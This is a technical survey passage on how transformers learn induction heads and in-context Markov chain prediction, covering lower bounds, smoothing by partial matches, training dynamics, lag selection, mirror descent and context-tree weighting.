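A single attention layer cannot work as an induction head, but in principle a large enough one could solve the same task by another method. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a lower bound on its size. The task is to output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the product of the single layer's number of heads, vector dimension and bits of precision must grow at least in proportion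 to $n$. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and about $\log n$ bits of precision.

The proof turns the layer into a communication protocol. Alice has a list of $N$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. They build a prompt with Alice's bits in every second position. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the prompt ends with another question mark. The correct output is the bit Bob wants.

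The last query is always a question mark, so Alice can compute the attention scores of her tokens without knowing Bob's choice. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her tokens' values and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds the contribution of his tokens and gets the layer's output. Since this works for whichever bit he chose, her message must contain at least $N$ bits. The message length is proportional to heads times dimension times precision, which gives the bound. Bob can apply any function to the result, so even an arbitrarily large MLP after the attention layer would not help.

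Rajaraman and colleagues proved a similar bound for chains of order three. To estimate the next-token probabilities to within $1/(3T)$, one layer with $H$ heads, vectors of $d$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision must satisfy

$$2pH+dp+2\ge T/3.$$

For a layer with 12 heads, 768-dimensional vectors and 16-bit precision, this bound rules out only prompts longer than about 38,000 tokens. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that such lower bounds are trade-offs between the number of heads, dimension and precision, so they do not show that a given number of heads fails at every dimension and precision. In practice, training seems to be more limiting than this bound, since the one-layer transformers of Bondaschi and colleagues failed even on first-order chains.

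### Counting partial matches

The exact-match constructions let the attention scores grow without limit, so that everything except an exact match gets zero weight. D'Angelo and colleagues worked out what the $k$-head circuit computes when the scores stay finite. Let $c_s$ be the number of places, out of $k$, where the context before position $s$ agrees with the current context. If each agreement adds $\beta$ to the score, the prediction is

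$$\hat p(m)=\frac{e^\kappa/V+\sum_s e^{\beta c_s}\,\mathbb 1[x_s=m]}{e^\kappa+\sum_s e^{\beta c_s}}.$$

The sums run over all positions with a full context before them. The terms with $\kappa$ come from an optional beginning-of-sequence token whose value is split equally among the $V$ tokens. In the general version, each of the $k$ places has its own $\beta$.

For example, let $k=2$ and $\beta=2$, with no beginning-of-sequence token. Suppose that the prompt contains one exact match, followed by A, and five half matches, all followed by B, and that every position matches in at least one place. The exact match has weight $e^4\approx54.6$ and each half match $e^2\approx7.4$, so the probability of A is

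$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+5e^2}\approx0.60.$$

Exact counting gives 1. The answer depends strongly on how sharp the attention is:

| $\beta$ | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain token frequencies) | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.97 |
| Infinite (exact counting) | 1 |

This formula is a mixture of predictors of different orders. With $\gamma=e^\beta-1$, a position that matches in both places has weight $e^{2\beta}=1+2\gamma+\gamma^2$, and a position that matches in only one has weight $1+\gamma$. Each position therefore contributes 1 to the plain token frequencies and $\gamma$ to a one-token count for each place that matches. Exact matches also contribute $\gamma^2$ to the two-token count. In the example, orders zero, one and two have 7%, 49% and 45% of the total weight, and their predictions for A are 1/6, 2/7 and 1.

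Long before transformers, language modellers who predicted words from counts of n-grams (short word sequences) faced the same shortage of matches. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, from 1980, takes a weighted average of the estimates from contexts of length 0 to $k$. Its weights are the same for every text, whereas the attention circuit's weights depend on the counts in the prompt. If there is no exact match, the highest-order term disappears and the prediction uses only the shorter contexts. Katz's 1987 back-off method makes this switch abruptly, by using the longest context that has occurred before. The attention circuit approaches such a rule as $\beta$ grows.

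Both classical methods always shorten the context by keeping the most recent tokens and dropping the older ones. The circuit also counts positions where only the older token matches the current context.

The beginning-of-sequence token provides additive smoothing, as it does for first-order chains. For a chain of any order, it adds $\alpha$ to every count if its attention score exceeds that of an exact match by $\ln(\alpha V)$ and attention is otherwise very sharp.

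### Trained models and classical estimators

Whether 0.60 is a better answer than 1 in the example depends on how the rows of the table are related. D'Angelo and colleagues tested two cases, both with order two and five possible tokens. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true next-token distribution, or the extra log loss compared with a predictor that knows that distribution.

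In the first case the rows are independent and uniformly random, so a half match comes from an unrelated row and has no information about the current one. Partial matches can still help. Tokens from many unrelated rows are spread fairly evenly over the vocabulary, so including them is like adding a noisy constant to every count. As the prompt grows, exact matches become more common and the attention should become sharper. An approximate formula in the paper, which treats all contexts as equally common and independent of one another, gives the right $\beta$ as 1.6 for prompts of 32 tokens, 2.0 for 64 and 4.4 for 1,024.

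Without a beginning-of-sequence token, a hand-built circuit with $\beta=100$ had the same large errors on short prompts as exact counting. With $\beta$ set by the formula, its error was close to that of add-one smoothing, which is Bayes-optimal here. Trained transformers also came close to the optimum, and they spread their attention over exact and partial matches as this circuit did. With a beginning-of-sequence token, even very sharp attention was nearly optimal, and the trained models attended to exact matches and that token while largely ignoring partial matches.

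In the second case the rows are related. All contexts that end in the same token share a parent distribution $q$, and each row is a random variation on it. The parameter that controls the variation is 5, which means that if a predictor knew $q$, its best estimate after $N$ exact matches would be

$$\frac{N(m)+5q(m)}{N+5},$$

where $N(m)$ is the number of matches followed by $m$. After a single exact match, five sixths of the estimate should come from the shared distribution. The predictor does not know $q$, but it can learn about it from half matches that agree in the most recent token.

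A circuit with two trainable numbers, one $\beta$ for each place, did about as well here as fully trained transformers, including a standard one with an MLP block and layer normalisation. All of them had clearly lower error than counting plus any fixed constant. They still attended to partial matches when a beginning-of-sequence token was available, and they gave more weight to a match in the more recent token than to one in the older token. The heavier weight is reasonable because only contexts with the same most recent token share a parent distribution. D'Angelo and colleagues have no proof, however, of which weights are best for either kind of data.

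Adding a constant is a weak baseline in the second case because it ignores the relation between rows. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing with well-chosen weights would be a fairer one. The Bayes-optimal predictor has no simple formula for these related rows, so the comparison also does not show how much improvement is still possible.

The single-head constructions are less suited to this kind of smoothing. Their codes give the oldest token the largest weight, so the most similar inexact matches are contexts that share the oldest tokens. In the table of codes, A A has a similarity of 0.95 to the current context A B, while B B, which shares its most recent token, has only 0.32. This makes no difference with infinitely sharp attention, but with finite scores the circuit would mostly use contexts with a different parent distribution. Reversing the weights would solve the problem in the three-layer version,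 but in the two-layer version the MLP could then no longer identify the oldest token by its large share of the code.

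## Higher-order Markov chains: what training finds

The two-layer circuit for a chain of order $k$ has $k$ first-layer heads, each copying a different earlier token. The architecture does not determine which head copies which token. If two heads start with identical weights and the rest of the model uses them in the same way, they receive identical gradients and stay identical throughout training. Random starting weights make the heads differ slightly, but all of them may still learn to copy from the same position, which Cheng and colleagues call head collapse. A proof that training finds the circuit must either show how the heads come to differ or assume that they differ from the start.

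*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proved convergence for chains of any order under that assumption. Its theorem also covers a feed-forward layer, which Nichani and colleagues' single-parent proof omits.

### A feed-forward layer that selects the context

In their data, each token depends on $k$ earlier tokens at fixed distances, such as one and two places back, and every prompt has a new table of next-token probabilities. The model has to find these distances within a window of the previous $M$ positions.

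The first layer has $M$ heads. Each head has one trainable score per distance, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights, so the head's output is a weighted average of the tokens in the window. The feed-forward layer then multiplies entries of different heads' outputs to form a feature vector $\phi$. It has one trainable number $c_S$ for each set $S$ of at most $D$ heads. If $v^{(h)}$ is the output of head $h$ at one position and $u^{(h)}$ its output at another, the dot product of the two feature vectors is

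$$\phi(v)\cdot\phi(u)=\sum_S c_S^2\prod_{h\in S}v^{(h)}\cdot u^{(h)}.$$

Suppose that head $h$ copies exactly the token $h$ places back. The product for a set $S$ is then 1 if the two contexts agree at every distance in $S$, and 0 otherwise. A normalisation step divides by the sum of all the $c_S^2$, so the similarity between the context of position $i$ and the current context is

$$s_i=\sum_S p_S\,\mathbb 1[\text{the contexts agree at every distance in }S],\qquad p_S=\frac{c_S^2}{\sum_{S'}c_{S'}^2}.$$

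The second attention layer averages the tokens, weighting position $i$ in proportion to $e^{a s_i}$, where $a$ is the layer's only trainable parameter. When $a$ is large and one set has nearly all the weight $p_S$, the model counts the tokens that followed exact matches on that set. Chen and colleagues call this a generalised induction head.

In Nichani and colleagues' circuit, every matching token adds to the attention score. Here, if all the weight is on the set {1, 2}, a context that matches at only one of the two positions scores no higher than one that matches at neither.

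### Which positions win

The set that training selects is the one with the highest modified $\chi^2$ mutual information,

$$\tilde I(S)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_z\mu(z)^2\Big(\sum_x\frac{\mu(x\mid z)^2}{\mu(x)}-1\Big)\Big].$$

Here $z$ runs over the possible combinations of tokens at the distances in $S$, $x$ runs over the possible next tokens, and $\mu$ gives their long-run frequencies under the table $\pi$. The ordinary $\chi^2$ information has $\mu(z)$ in place of $\mu(z)^2$. The extra factor of $\mu(z)$ is the probability that another position in the prompt has the same tokens $z$. It comes from the gradient at the start of training, when the second layer's attention is almost uniform. Increasing $c_S$ then moves a little attention to the positions that match on $S$, and the benefit depends on how informative a match is and how many matches there are.

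The extra factor penalises large sets, because each additional position makes matches rarer. Adding a position to the full set of true parents always lowers the score, since the new position adds no information about the next token. If all contexts are equally common and there are $V$ possible tokens, $\tilde I(S)$ is the ordinary information divided by $V^{|S|}$. Adding another parent then raises the score only if it multiplies the information by more than $V$.

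This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the chain has order two, the rows of its transition table are drawn independently at random, and all contexts are equally common. The information from one parent is then roughly proportional to $V-1$ and the information from both is roughly proportional to $V^2-1$, so adding the second parent multiplies the information by $V+1$. The full set meets the condition, but only by 20% with five possible tokens and 2% with fifty.

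If the rows are related, the second parent can easily fail the test. For example, suppose there are five tokens, and the information is 0.7 for one parent and 1.2 for both together. The modified scores are then 0.14 and 0.048, so the model selects one parent and ignores the other. Something similar would probably happen in the second test case of D'Angelo and colleagues, where contexts that end in the same token have similar rows.

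The penalty does not depend on prompt length. Chen and colleagues present it as a sensible balance because large contexts rarely recur in a short prompt, but a parent that fails the test stays excluded even when prompts are long enough to estimate its effect accurately. The theorem also requires long prompts, so it guarantees convergence to counting on the selected set, which may have a higher loss than counting on the true parents. For equally common contexts, they show that the selected set is the true one if each token has a single parent, or if the number of parents is known and the feed-forward layer uses only sets of that size.

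### Three stages

The proof trains one part of the model at a time.

| Stage | Weights in training | Outcome | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed-forward numbers $c_S$ | One set $S^*$ dominates | Exponential |
| 2 | Position scores of the heads | The heads for $S^*$ become exact copiers | Remaining error shrinks like one over time |
| 3 | Second-layer weight $a$ | Attention moves to the matches | Fast at first, then very slow |

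In the first stage, the logarithm of $c_S^2$ grows at a rate proportional to $a\tilde I(S)$, minus a term that is the same for every set. The ratio of $c_S^2$ for the best set to its value for any other set therefore grows exponentially, however small the difference between their scores.

In the second stage, a head may mostly copy the token two places back, where distance two belongs to $S^*$. Shifting some of its attention to distance three amounts to partly replacing 2 with 3 in the set. This makes the prediction worse because $S^*$ has the highest score, so the gradient pushes the attention back to distance two. Heads whose distances are outside $S^*$ hardly change because the feed-forward layer no longer uses their output.

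The theorem covers the third stage until $a$ reaches one eighth of $\log T$, where $T$ is the prompt length. A match then has $T^{1/8}$ times the weight of a non-match, which is only 2.4 times for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. For a chain of order two with five possible tokens, about one position in 25 matches, so the matches together get about 9% of the attention. The bound on the distance from exact counting shrinks like $T^{-1/8}$, so halving it requires a prompt 256 times as long.

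Unlike the transformers that D'Angelo and colleagues trained, this model cannot use partial matches. A moderate $a$ only mixes exact-match counts with plain token frequencies.

### How far the heads are tilted at the start

The proof assumes that head $h$ already prefers distance $h$ before training. Chen and colleagues describe this as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads, but the required tilt is large. Let $r$ be the gap between the best and second-best values of $\tilde I$, divided by the best. Their condition on the scores means that each head must start with at least a share

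$$\Big(1+\frac{r}{14}\Big)^{-1/(2M)}$$

of its attention on its own distance. Even in the most favourable case, $r=1$, this is 98.9% for three heads, and it is higher for more heads or a smaller gap. The second stage therefore only sharpens heads that are almost exact copiers already. Which head copies which token is an assumption of the theorem.

With as many heads as positions in the window, the heads also don't have to select which tokens to copy. The feed-forward layer makes the selection instead, and its form suits the task unusually well. A wide enough ordinary MLP block could approximate this layer, but the theorem doesn't show that training one would give the same result. The feature vectors are also very long, with about 15 million entries for 50 possible tokens, a window of ten and sets of up to three positions.

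Like the single-parent theorem, this one uses the population loss and requires every transition probability to exceed some positive minimum. Unlike that theorem, it doesn't require the last token to be drawn at random.

### Training all the weights together

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on chains with three possible tokens, parents one and two places back, a window of three and prompts of 100 tokens. When they trained in stages, the model behaved as predicted, even though each head initially put only about 91% of its attention on its own distance.

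They then trained all the weights at once, adding ordinary query, key and value matrices to the first layer and using a more standard layer normalisation. They also reduced the initial tilt to about 57%. At first, the wrong set, {2, 3}, dominated. Later the true set, {1, 2}, became dominant and the loss dropped sharply, but the true set's weight $p_S$ settled at about 0.6, with two other sets at about 0.2 each. The heads learned to copy single tokens. The query and key matrices stayed close to zero, which supports the simplification to position scores.

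The data probably explain the early success of the wrong set. All Dirichlet parameters were 0.01, so nearly every context had one almost certain successor. In a fully deterministic chain of order two, the tokens two and three places back determine the token one place back, and therefore also the next one. The set {2, 3} is then as informative as the true parents. Selecting the true parents is therefore unusually hard in this experiment, even though predicting the next token is unusually easy.

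The rates in Chen and colleagues' theorem suggest that the last two stages would not appear naturally in joint training, although they expect all three stages to do so because the speeds are so different. The gradients of the position scores are proportional to $a$, which starts at $T^{-3/2}$ or less, so the second stage takes a time of order at least $T^{5/2}$. If $a$ could also change during this stage, it would grow to order one in a time that doesn't depend on $T$, long before the heads had finished training. The second attention layer would then start to match tokens early, as it does in experiments on first-order chains.

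After training in stages, the model also worked on other prompt lengths, which the single-parent model cannot handle. Chen and colleagues tested it on prompts of 10 to 1,000 tokens and with Dirichlet parameters of up to 0.2. The loss generally fell as prompts got longer, apart from a small rise just above 100 tokens for the least predictable chains.

### Why training pauses at shorter contexts

In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied the same kind of task without biasing the heads in advance. They trained a simplified two-layer transformer with two first-layer heads on chains of order two, with five possible tokens and 32-token prompts. Both heads first spread their attention evenly, then shifted it to the previous token. The loss plateaued while the model predicted from counts using one token of context. Finally, one head shifted its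 attention to the token two places back, and the loss dropped again. In a run with chains of order three, the plateaus matched the losses from counting with contexts of zero, one and two tokens.

Their explanation is that counting with too short a context is a near-stationary point of the loss, where the gradient is almost zero. Suppose the current token is A and the token before it is equally likely to be A or B. The true probability that B comes next is 0.9 if the earlier token is A and 0.1 if it is B. A model that uses only the current token predicts 0.5 in both cases, which is 0.4 too low in the first and 0.4 too high in the second. If a small change to the weights leaves the model still ignoring the earlier token, it shifts both predictions equally, and to first order the gain in one case cancels the loss in the other.

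The model can escape only by using the older token, which requires a first-layer head to copy that token and the second layer to compare the copy. If both changes are missing, making just one has no effect on the output, so the gradient for each is zero. Gibson and colleagues found the same obstacle in their reduced model of first-order chains, where, apart from corrections that vanish in long prompts, the first useful term is a product of one parameter from each layer. If both heads already copy the previous token, as in the experiment, the obstacle is instead that their attention is so sharp that small changes to the scores barely affect it.

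Varre and colleagues proved this for contexts of any length below the full one, in a transformer whose first-layer attention depends only on positions. Let $c$ be the scale of the attention scores. At the weights that count with a shorter context, the size of the gradient is at most of order

$$\sqrt c\;\mathbb E\big[\|p-\hat p\|^2\big]+T\sqrt c\,e^{-c},$$

where $p$ is the true next-token distribution given the shorter context and $\hat p$ is the estimate from counts. The first term reflects the limited number of matches, and the second reflects attention that is not perfectly sharp. The paper describes the first term as exponentially small in $T$, which is too optimistic, because the squared error of an estimated frequency normally shrinks like $1/T$. The gradient still vanishes for long prompts and large $c$, but more slowly.

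This result explains why plateaus exist, but it doesn't show that gradient descent reaches the near-stationary points, how long it stays near them or in which direction it leaves. Under some additional assumptions, counting matches on only the token two places back is also near-stationary. When the rows of the table are independent, neither token matters more than the other, so the theorem doesn't explain why both heads moved to the previous token first.

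### How similar heads separate

The proof closest to explaining this separation concerns a simpler task. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) uses one fixed higher-order chain for all sequences, so the model can store the rule in its weights and doesn't have to infer it from the prompt. The next token depends on three groups of four earlier positions, and some groups influence it more than others. The transformer has one layer with three heads.

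All three heads first attended to the most influential group. One head then moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. When the attention weights of all heads started at exactly zero, the model learned only the first group. When all groups were equally influential, random differences determined which one the heads learned first, and the model then learned the other two at about the same time. With too little training data, the best models left out the least influential groups.

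In their theoretical analysis, Yüksel and colleagues replaced the chain with a regression on independent inputs and studied gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the population loss. They proved that, from suitable starting points, $h$ identical heads all converge to the most influential position, and each supplies $1/h$ of its effect. If the heads start out differing by a small amount $\epsilon$, they stay close to this common path for a time of at least order $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Making $\epsilon$ a thousand times smaller adds only a fixed amount to this guaranteed time.

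Once the heads together account for the strongest position, the remaining error comes from the other positions, so a head can lower the loss by moving to one of them. The mutual-information objective that made heads collapse in the work of Cheng and colleagues doesn't reward this move, because it scores each head separately. While the moving head still attends partly to the old position, it applies its new rule to the wrong token, and the other heads learn to cancel this unwanted output. Yüksel and colleagues proved that the moving head reaches the second position, provided that it starts with a slight bias towards it and doesn't return to the first. The proof also assumes that the other heads adjust instantly. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) likewise treats specialisation as symmetry breaking, and exactly describes stochastic gradient descent for a high-dimensional regression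 task that attention solves by itself.

### Proofs without separate stages

Yüksel and colleagues train the attention and value weights together, but their model has one layer and a fixed rule. Muşat and colleagues train both layers of an induction head together, but only for recalling a single label. The training proof in *What One Cannot, Two Can* covers only first-order chains and again proceeds in stages.

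*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) studies a target closer to a mixture of orders, combining a fixed rule based on the last three tokens with an in-context rule that matches one token. The paper describes four phases of training: the model partly learns the fixed rule, learning of the induction head plateaus, the induction head emerges abruptly, and training converges. But because the in-context rule matches only one token, the model never has to divide several parents among its heads. None of these proofs covers joint training of two layers on chains with several parents and a new transition table in every prompt.

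## Prompts that differ in their dependency structure

In the proofs about causal trees and higher-order chains, the same earlier positions matter in every prompt, so a model can store that pattern in its weights. If the pattern changes from prompt to prompt, the model has to infer it from the prompt itself.

D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, studied a simple version of this problem. All their sequences share one transition matrix $\pi$, which the model can store. For each sequence, they draw the lag $k$, the distance from each token back to its parent, from a short list. A sequence with lag 2 is in effect two independent, interleaved chains.

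### Weighing the possible lags

The Bayes-optimal predictor makes one prediction per lag and averages them, weighting each lag by its probability given the prompt:

$$\hat p(s)=\sum_k w_k\,\pi(s\mid x_{T+1-k}),\qquad w_k\propto\prod_{i=m+1}^{T}\pi(x_i\mid x_{i-k}).$$

Here $m$ is the largest lag on the list. The product leaves out the first $m$ tokens, which are independent draws and contain no information about the lag.

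One example is a two-state chain in which each position repeats its parent's state with probability 0.9. The parent is either one or two positions back (lag 1 or 2), and the prompt is A B A B B A. The last two columns show each lag's probability divided by the sum for both lags.

| Position | Token | Probability if lag 1 | Probability if lag 2 | Share of lag 1 | Share of lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
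| 3 | A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 6 | A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The products are 0.0009 for lag 1 and 0.0081 for lag 2, so lag 2 has a probability of 0.9. Under lag 1 the next token's parent is the final A, and under lag 2 it is the B before it. The probability that the next token is A is therefore $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=0.18$.

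Position 6 adds no evidence, because its two candidate parents are both B. Neighbouring tokens in this chain differ half the time if the lag is 2, but only a tenth of the time if it is 1. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 for the true lag therefore takes about 5 tokens on average if the lag is 2, and 26 if it is 1. In long prompts, nearly all the weight goes to one lag, and the average becomes the maximum likelihood choice, the lag under which the prompt is most probable.

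A model could instead ignore the special structure and count matches, since a chain with lag $k$ is also a chain of order $k$. This would need far more data. With five possible tokens and lags up to 5, a model that has stored $\pi$ only has to choose among five lags, while the full table has $5^5=3{,}125$ rows of five probabilities each. A 128-token prompt, the length D'Angelo and colleagues used, would contain about 0.04 earlier matches for the current context on average.

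### Three layers that select a lag

D'Angelo and colleagues constructed a three-layer disentangled transformer that makes this choice.

The first layer uses $\log\pi(x_i\mid x_j)$ as the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$, and position scores block every distance that is not a possible lag. After the softmax, the attention weights exactly equal the shares in the table. The layer stores each share in a slot for the parent's position.

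The second layer averages the shares over the prompt. With $K$ consecutive lags, each head attends to every $K$-th position, and $K$ heads together cover the whole prompt. The heads split the positions this way because shares for different lags can land in the same slot. For example, the lag-2 share from position 10 and the lag-1 share from position 9 are both in slot 8.

The third layer attends only to the possible parents of the next token. The score for lag $k$ is $\beta$ times that lag's average share, so the layer copies mainly from the lag with the highest average share. The output matrix then applies $\pi$ to the copied token. D'Angelo and colleagues call this circuit a selective induction head. It selects a lag using evidence from the whole prompt, whereas an ordinary induction head finds its source by matching tokens.

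In the example, the average shares are 0.4 for lag 1 and 0.6 for lag 2. Setting $\beta=11$ gives lag 2 a weight of 0.9, as in the Bayesian calculation. But an average doesn't grow as evidence accumulates. If the true lag is 1, the average shares settle at 0.532 and 0.468, and $\beta=11$ leaves a third of the weight on the wrong lag however long the prompt gets. The trained models learned large values of $\beta$, which avoid this problem.

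Because the circuit adds shares instead of multiplying probabilities, it approaches maximum likelihood for long prompts and large $\beta$ only if the true lag has the highest expected share. With two lags this always holds. If $p$ is the row of $\pi$ for the true parent and $q$ the row for the other candidate, the true lag's expected share is larger by

$$\frac12\sum_s\frac{(p(s)-q(s))^2}{p(s)+q(s)},$$

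which is zero only if the rows are identical. D'Angelo and colleagues also proved that the true lag's expected share is at least as large as any other's when the candidate parents are independent of one another, and they proved the same inequality for probabilities without normalisation. The general case rests on numerical checks.

A third lag makes the proof harder because it changes the normalising sum. Suppose the true parent gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a second candidate gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and a third gives them 1 and 0. The true lag's expected share is then 0.34, less than the second candidate's 0.36. A general proof has to show that such cases never outweigh the others in the average over all earlier tokens.

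In experiments with five possible tokens, the construction matched maximum likelihood, and trained three-layer models matched the construction. Standard transformers with ordinary query, key and value matrices were among these models, and their first-layer attention also followed $\log\pi$. With only one head in the second layer, trained models did better than the single-head construction, which must discard part of the evidence. D'Angelo and colleagues could not determine how these models combined the shares.

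In experiments, two-layer attention-only models failed on lags 1, 2 and 3 with every tested combination of one and three heads per layer, but no theorem shows that two layers are too few. Using more than three layers brought no improvement.

### Several lags at once

D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, let the lag change from token to token. Each prompt has hidden weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ that sum to one, and each token picks lag $g$ with probability $\lambda_g$:

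$$P(x_t=s\mid\text{past})=\sum_{g=1}^m\lambda_g\,\pi(s\mid x_{t-g}).$$

They draw each prompt's weights uniformly from all possible combinations and keep $\pi$ fixed. The task is now to estimate the weights instead of choosing one lag. The Bayes-optimal predictor uses the posterior mean of the weights, which has no simple formula because the likelihood is a product of sums.

Mirror descent, in the form used here, is a gradient method for quantities that must stay positive and sum to one. Instead of adding a multiple of the gradient to the weights, it multiplies each weight by an exponential and rescales:

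$$\lambda_g\leftarrow\frac{\lambda_g\,e^{\eta\,\partial\ell/\partial\lambda_g}}{\sum_h\lambda_h\,e^{\eta\,\partial\ell/\partial\lambda_h}},$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the prompt and $\eta$ the step size. If all weights start at $1/m$, the derivative for lag $g$ is $m$ times the sum of that lag's shares, the same shares as before. One step therefore gives weights proportional to $\exp(\eta m\times\text{sum of shares})$, which is what the third layer of the selective induction head already computes. The lag-selecting circuit uses a very large step, and this task needs a moderate one.

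The new construction also has three layers but needs only one head in each. It stores shares by lag instead of by position, so the second layer can average over all positions without mixing different lags.

D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that one step with $\eta=1/(m+1)$ agrees to first order with the posterior mean when the prompt contains little evidence. For a small gradient, the step moves each weight by $\eta/m$ times the difference between its derivative and the average derivative. The posterior mean under a linearised likelihood moves by $1/(m(m+1))$ times the same difference, which equals the step's movement when $\eta=1/(m+1)$.

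The prompt A B A B B A, with the same $\pi$ as before, shows how close the two are:

| Estimate | Weight on lag 2 | Probability of A next |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| One mirror descent step, $\eta=1/3$ | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.71 | 0.33 |

Running mirror descent to convergence gives the maximum likelihood weights, which are worse here than a single step.

The gradient grows with the prompt length $T$, so a fixed step size would eventually push all the weight onto one lag. Their second theorem gives a stable step size of order $1/T$. With this step size, the circuit uses the average shares multiplied by a constant $\beta$, which is the natural form for attention.

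This scaling keeps the step stable but doesn't make the estimate converge to the truth. In the two-state example, in the limit of long prompts, $\beta=13.7$ gives the right answer if the true weight on lag 2 is 0.75, but gives 0.37 if the true weight is 0.25. Consistent with this, the one-step estimator in the experiments was close to the Bayesian predictor on short prompts but did worse than it on longer ones, even though D'Angelo and Flammarion tuned the step size.

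Trained three-layer models, both disentangled and standard, matched the one-step estimator in accuracy and had similar attention patterns, which is good evidence for the proposed circuit. Five-layer models performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent, and slightly better in some runs on long sequences. However, they were compared only by their errors, and there is no construction for several steps.

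### When the length of the context varies

In a variable-order Markov chain, the number of earlier tokens that affect the next token depends on the tokens themselves. For instance, the current token may be enough to determine the next-token probabilities when it is B or C, but when it is A, the token before it may also be needed. The possible contexts are then B, C, AA, BA and CA, which form the leaves of a context tree. The model has to infer both the tree and the next-token probabilities at its leaves.

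The central question is whether to distinguish longer contexts or pool them. Suppose A and B are the only tokens, and A has been the current token 8 times, followed 6 times by A and twice by B. Under a uniform prior on the probability that A comes next, a particular sequence of outcomes with $a$ As and $b$ Bs has probability $a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$. Pooling gives $6!\,2!/9!=1/252$. If AA and BA were each followed by A 3 times and by B once, treating them separately gives $(3!\,1!/5!)^2=1/400$, so pooling is favoured. The table shows what happens with ten times as much data.

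| Outcomes after the two longer contexts | 8 observations | 80 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters A after both | Pooling favoured 1.6 to 1 | Pooling favoured 4.2 to 1 |
| Always A after one, half A after the other | Separation favoured 1.7 to 1 | Separation favoured 1.2 million to 1 |

The Bayesian calculation penalises longer contexts without an explicit rule, because a model with more unknown probabilities divides its probability among more possible outcomes and so gives each one less. This penalty grows slowly with the amount of data, while evidence for a real difference accumulates with every observation.

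Context-tree weighting, a data-compression method that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, performs this comparison for every branch of the tree. It starts from the longest contexts and computes

$$P^w_s=\rho\,P^e_s+(1-\rho)\prod_q P^w_{qs}.$$

$P^e_s$ is the probability of all the tokens that followed context $s$ when its occurrences are pooled, and the product runs over the contexts one token longer than $s$. The prior probability that the tree stops at $s$ is $\rho$, except at the maximum length $D$, where the tree always stops. If the trees come from this prior, the method is Bayes-optimal.

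Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains*, compared transformers with this optimum on three-symbol sequences of 1,536 tokens and trees of depth up to 5. One-layer models did only slightly better than a predictor based on single-token frequencies. Models with two or more layers and eight heads per layer nearly matched context-tree weighting throughout the prompt. Adding layers brought small gains up to about four layers. Attention-only models did considerably worse, although they handle chains of known order well.

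The likely reason is that softmax attention returns frequencies, but the comparison needs counts. A frequency of 75% may come from 3 out of 4 occurrences or 300 out of 400, which need very different weights. Zhou, Tian and Diggavi showed how a transformer can recover the counts by also measuring which tokens came before each context. If 30% of the 1,000 tokens so far are A, and B preceded 20% of those As, the context BA has occurred about 60 times. An MLP block can multiply these numbers and compute the probabilities $P^e_s$.

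The full construction has $D+2$ layers. The first copies the recent tokens, the second collects the frequencies, and the remaining $D$ run the recursion from the longest contexts to the shortest. The output is a weighted average of the smoothed predictions from contexts of every length. This resembles smoothing across context lengths in fixed-order chains, but with the exact Bayesian weights. The MLP blocks must be wide enough to approximate the required functions, and the proof gives no bound on their width.

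This construction doesn't explain why two layers are nearly enough. Zhou, Tian and Diggavi built the two attention steps by hand and trained only the final MLP block and output layer. Given the counts, this hybrid performed about as well as an ordinary two-layer transformer, and removing count information made it worse. A single MLP block can apparently learn to approximate the weights well without the recursion. It remains open whether gradient descent provably finds either solution.

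### The simplest adequate order

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on an equal mix of first-order and third-order Markov chains. Every first-order chain is also a third-order chain in which only the most recent token affects the next, so a model could use third-order counts for everything. The trained models instead used first-order counts on first-order sequences and third-order counts on third-order ones. Models trained on a mix of orders one and two behaved analogously.

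The explanation is the same Bayesian comparison, applied to whole tables. For a prompt $X$ of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, a standard approximation to the probability of the prompt under order $s$ is

$$\log p(X\mid s)\approx\log\hat p_s(X)-\frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T,$$

where $\hat p_s(X)$ is the best fit that any table of order $s$ can achieve. With three possible tokens, a first-order table has 6 free probabilities and a third-order table 54. On first-order data both fit almost equally well, so the penalty decides. On third-order data the advantage in fit grows in proportion to $T$ and eventually exceeds the penalty. Deora and colleagues state the approximation for prompts much longer than the order, but it really requires prompts much longer than the number of contexts, $V^s$. When most contexts have occurred only a few times, the formula overstates the penalty.

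Whether a model chooses the simpler order depends on its pretraining. Models trained only on order-two or order-three chains still used counts of that order on first-order sequences. The Bayesian account predicts this, because a predictor that gives first-order chains no separate prior probability has no simpler hypothesis to choose. In mixed training, first-order prediction emerged even when only a tenth of the sequences were first-order, but a high share of first-order sequences made third-order prediction slow or impossible to learn.

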